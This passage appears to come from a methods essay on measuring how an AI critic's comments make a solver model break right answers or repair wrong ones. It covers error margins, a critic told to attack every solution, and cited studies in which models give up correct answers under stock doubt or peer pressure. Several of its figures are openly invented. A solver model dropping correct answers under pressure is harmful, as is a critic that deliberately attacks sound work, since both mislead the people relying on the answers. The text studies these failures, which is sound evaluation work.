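The difference between the stripped critique and the re-ask is the effect of content, which adds 4 points of harm and 26 of repair. The difference between the full and stripped critiques is the effect of presentation, which adds 14 points of harm and 4 of repair. Presentation therefore accounts for most of the harm the critic adds but little of the repair, which comes mainly from the content of its comments.

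The length of the re-ask matters because, in Hu and Qu's experiment, almost twice as many right answers became wrong after neutral reminders as after a short request. If 8% of right solutions here had become wrong after a longer re-ask, the comments would have added no harm.

### How certain the differences are

If we treat the full and stripped critiques as independent samples of 200 right solutions, the standard error of the difference in harm is

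√(0.22 × 0.78/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) = 0.035

The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, so presentation adds 14 ± 7 points of harm. By the same method, content adds 26 ± 8 points of repair. Either of the two smaller effects could be zero, since content adds 4 ± 5 points of harm and presentation adds 4 ± 10 points of repair.

These margins are probably too wide, because the solver revised the same solutions after every message. It may abandon some shaky correct answers whatever the message says. Those answers become wrong in both conditions, so they don't affect the difference, which depends only on solutions that become wrong after one message but stay correct after the other.

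Let b be the number of right solutions that only the full critique broke, c the number that only the stripped critique broke, and n the total. The standard error of the difference is then

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that 12 of the 16 solutions broken by the stripped critique also broke after the full one. Then b = 32 and c = 4, and the margin falls from ±7 to ±5.6 points. If only about 3 or 4 solutions had broken after both critiques, as expected by chance, pairing would not have narrowed the margin.

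Pairing could also help assess the 4 points of harm from content. Suppose 6 of the 8 solutions broken by re-asking also broke after the stripped critique. Of the remaining breaks, 10 would have occurred only after the stripped critique and 2 only after re-asking. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so it would be some evidence that the comments themselves break right answers.

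Random variation in the solver's answers reduces the overlap, so it helps to run each message several times per solution and average the results. Solutions to the same problem are also likely to break together, and the experimenter has to allow for this. One way is to recalculate the interval many times from random samples of problems, keeping all the solutions to each sampled problem.

### A solver that is usually right

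Half of the solutions in the test are correct, but a deployed solver may be correct much more often. The accuracy identity gives the result for each message at two levels of initial accuracy.

| Message | Solver right 50% of the time | Solver right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Re-ask | 53.0% | 87.4% |
| "This is wrong" | 48.0% | 75.2% |
| Full critique | 59.0% | 74.2% |
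| Stripped critique | 64.0% | 86.4% |

Both critiques help the weaker solver and harm the stronger one. For the stronger solver, which is right 90% of the time, the stripped critique repairs 3.6 answers in every 100 but breaks 7.2. It should therefore be withheld from that solver, even though it is much better than the other critique.

Under the break-even rule of Vasudev and colleagues, the stripped critique is worth sending only if the solver fails more than 18% of the time, and the full critique only if it fails more than 35% of the time. The full critique beats the stripped one only when the solver fails more than about 78% of the time. These thresholds weight breaks and repairs equally. With the weights that Xu and colleagues used in training, where a break loses 1.6 and a repair gains 1.1, the threshold for the stripped critique rises to 24%.

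The case for withholding the stripped critique is weaker than it appears from the table. The loss of 3.6 points has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the harm rate. If the solver is known to be usually right, an experimenter should therefore test more correct solutions than incorrect ones. Testing 330 correct and 70 incorrect solutions would reduce the margin to ±2.9 points without increasing the total.

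The calculation also assumes that the rates stay the same for a stronger solver, but the re-ask figures are a reason to doubt this. Independent retries should leave average accuracy unchanged, yet re-asking lowers it from 90% to 87.4%. Either the request to check itself puts some pressure on the solver to change its answers, or the solutions in the balanced test were shakier than this solver's usual right answers. Choosing one right and one wrong solution to each problem would match their difficulty but exclude the easy problems that a strong solver never gets wrong. The test therefore needs a final check on an ordinary sample of the solver's work.

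### Telling the critic to attack or defend

In the main test, the critic decides when to object. Suppose it objects to 60 of the 200 correct solutions and approves the other 140. The solver then makes 40 of the 60 wrong, along with 4 of the 140, so the harm rate is 44 out of 200, or 22%.

An assigned-direction arm, in which the critic attacks every solution in one condition and defends every solution in another, might give these invented results.

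| Instruction to the critic | Harm rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 62% | 48% |
| Defend | 2% | 3% |

When the critic has to object to every solution, the solver breaks 124 right solutions instead of 44. If 40 of these are ones it also broke when the critic objected by choice, the other 84 come from the 140 solutions that the critic had left alone or praised. The solver gives up 60% of those 140, close to the 67% it gave up when the critic objected by choice. The solver's own judgment had done little to protect these answers. They had survived mainly because the critic didn't object, so a critic that objects more often could almost triple the harm rate.

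The defence reveals damage that the harm rate doesn't measure. Re-asking repaired 20 wrong solutions, but only 6 were repaired when the critic defended them, so the defence prevented 14 repairs. None of the 14 counts as a break, because those solutions were wrong both before and after. In the main test, the repair rate would hide this effect because it combines the effects of the critic's valid objections and its mistaken approvals.

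This critic must not have the answer key, unlike the malicious critic in the study by Ming and colleagues. That study found no consistent advantage for scholarly attacks over conversational ones. The more damaging style differed between solvers, so it would be sensible to test both and report the results separately.

On an open problem, the solver can drop a wrong answer and still fail to find the right one, so the gap between 62% harm and 48% repair doesn't show that it keeps its wrong answers more often than its right ones. The experimenter should also count how many wrong answers changed at all.

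### What rewriting changes besides tone

Stripping a critique cannot fully remove its verdict. Suppose the critic writes, "As a senior reviewer, I am certain this is wrong. Step 3 multiplies by the number of packs, but it should use the number of days." Deleting the first sentence removes the title, the explicit verdict and the confidence wording, but the second sentence still implies that the solution is wrong. No rewrite could remove that implication and keep the objection, so the effect of content always includes some effect of being told about an error.

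Critiques often mix tone and substance in the same sentence, so the tone can't always be deleted on its own. Kim and Khashabi used a model to find the first specific point where two arguments diverged and turn it into a brief comment. This method is useful for writing a stripped critique, but it would leave out any valid objection to a later step. A stripped critique would also have to avoid their phrasing, which presented the comment as a user's casual challenge.

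A model that rewrites a critique can also make it clearer, which may make it more persuasive. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording alone can change a judge model's scores in *Judging a Review by its Cover*. They used 674 human reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, along with 4,044 rewrites by language models. The rewrites were meant to change the wording but keep each review's judgments, arguments and recommendations. GPT-5-mini scored the reviews on 29 measures of content, such as analytical depth and constructiveness.

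Rewriting produced a statistically detectable shift in 23 of the 29 measures, but the direction depended on the scoring method. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, while a score for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The depth score came from comparing each review with one written by a person, so a rewrite may have lost points for sounding less like the human review. An experimenter therefore can't assume that rewriting always makes a critique more convincing, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

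Some of the 23 shifts are too small to matter. A score for relevance rose by 0.012 on a five-point scale, but it counts as sensitive because it hardly varied otherwise. Amirshahi and colleagues classed a measure as robust if they could show that its average shift was less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences, so a noisier measure can shift more and still pass. Six measures passed, all tied to concrete content, such as the number of insights or the presence of criticism. Three of those six were classified differently when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

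The judge in this study scored the reviews, not the papers. The results show that rewording can change how a model rates a critique, but not that rewording would change a verdict on the work under review or lead a solver to revise.

Some of the shifts could also reflect lost content. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs, two students to a pair, and in 94% of their judgments they considered the feedback in the original and the rewrite essentially equivalent. GPT-5-mini counted about a third of an insight fewer per review after rewriting. That drop narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance and was within its allowance for a robust measure, but we would expect such a drop if rewriting occasionally removed a point.

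In the combined test, a small loss of content during stripping would distort the repair result more than the harm result. Suppose 6% of the stripped critiques lost their useful comments and had the same effect as a re-ask. The intact ones would then have a repair rate of 37.7% instead of 36%, so presentation would add only 2.3 points of repair, not 4. The harm would fall only from 14 points to 13.7.

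To control for added clarity, the experimenter can have the same model rewrite the full critique while keeping its title, verdict and confidence wording. If that version broke 19% of right solutions, rewriting would account for 3 of the 14 points of harm, and the elements that stripping removed would account for the other 11. People who don't know the purpose of the test should also list the specific objections in each version and check that the lists match.

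### When the parts don't add up

In the invented figures, adding "This is wrong" to a re-ask raises harm by 14 points and repair by 4, and adding presentation to the stripped critique raises them by exactly the same amounts, which is unusually tidy. In real data, the effect of a verdict may depend on whether comments accompany it.

The results for GPT-4 Turbo in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* suggest that the effect of a verdict depends on the comments that come with it. The verdict "incorrect" raised the harm rate by 24.5 points over "Are you sure?" when given alone, but by 10.2 points when added to causal comments. Either figure could be called the effect of the verdict. The verdict increased repairs by almost the same amount in both cases. Perhaps specific comments gave the solver something to check, so it could reject a false verdict more often.

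But with only 49 right answers per message, the difference between 24.5 and 10.2 has a margin of about ±17 points if we treat the messages as independent. The combined test would do better, but it could still miss an interaction of less than about 9 points. Its results should include the verdict's effect both with and without comments, and should not assign each part a fixed share of the harm.

The test also removes the title, verdict and confidence wording together, so it can't show which of them caused the 14 points. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions of each critique. Restoring one element at a time to the stripped version would take fewer versions and reveal large separate effects, but not how the elements combine.

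### Other receivers

Each of these rates is specific to the solver tested. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5%. When all six agreed on the right answer, Gemma corrected 5.0% of its wrong answers and Qwen corrected 98.2%. The same messages would therefore seem far more persuasive in a test that used Qwen as the solver than in one that used Gemma.

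Models also differ in how much of their lost accuracy comes from pressure and how much from the content of the objection. In Ming and colleagues' tests on school science questions, stock doubt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy about half as much as scholarly objections did. For Qwen2.5 32B, it lowered accuracy only a little over a quarter as much (about 6 points against 21.6).

The solver's prompt also affects how it responds to peers. Qu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step reduced harm only when all the peers were wrong. Asking them to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change their answers at all. An operator who changes the solver's instructions or replaces the model should therefore measure its rates again.

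Even a clear difference between receivers needs repeated runs to confirm it. When Vasudev and colleagues removed the text of a warning, Qwen-3-8B's score rose by 2.3 points and GLM-4.7's fell by 2.3. These opposite changes may only reflect variation between runs, because GLM-4.7's score with the warning was 71.0% in this comparison and 66.7% in the main results for the same setting. That 4.3-point gap is larger than either change.

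### Knowing which solutions were right

Measuring the harm rate accurately requires a reliable answer key. Suppose the key is mistaken about 10 of the 200 solutions labelled right. At a repair rate of 36%, the stripped critique would lead the solver to correct 3 or 4 of them, and the experimenter would record each correction as a break. That could account for nearly a quarter of the 16 breaks recorded for the stripped critique. The same error would matter much less for the full critique, which has 44 breaks.

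A right final answer can also rest on bad reasoning. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* calls this spurious success and gives the example of a model that mistakes a correlation for a cause but still reaches the right conclusion. If a critic identifies the flaw and the solver then changes its answer, the change counts as harm even though the criticism was valid. Someone therefore has to check the original reasoning as well as the answer, at least when a correct answer becomes wrong after criticism.

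The solver's confidence is a poor substitute for an answer key. When the models Hu and Qu tested abandoned a right answer, they gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. Their confidence before the challenge barely predicted which right answers they would abandon, and simple filters based on confidence didn't reliably separate harmful changes from helpful ones. The combined test therefore works best for mathematics with known answers and programs with thorough tests. For essays, research plans or reviews of scientific papers, the experimenter could insert known flaws into some pieces, but would still need experts to establish that the others were sound.
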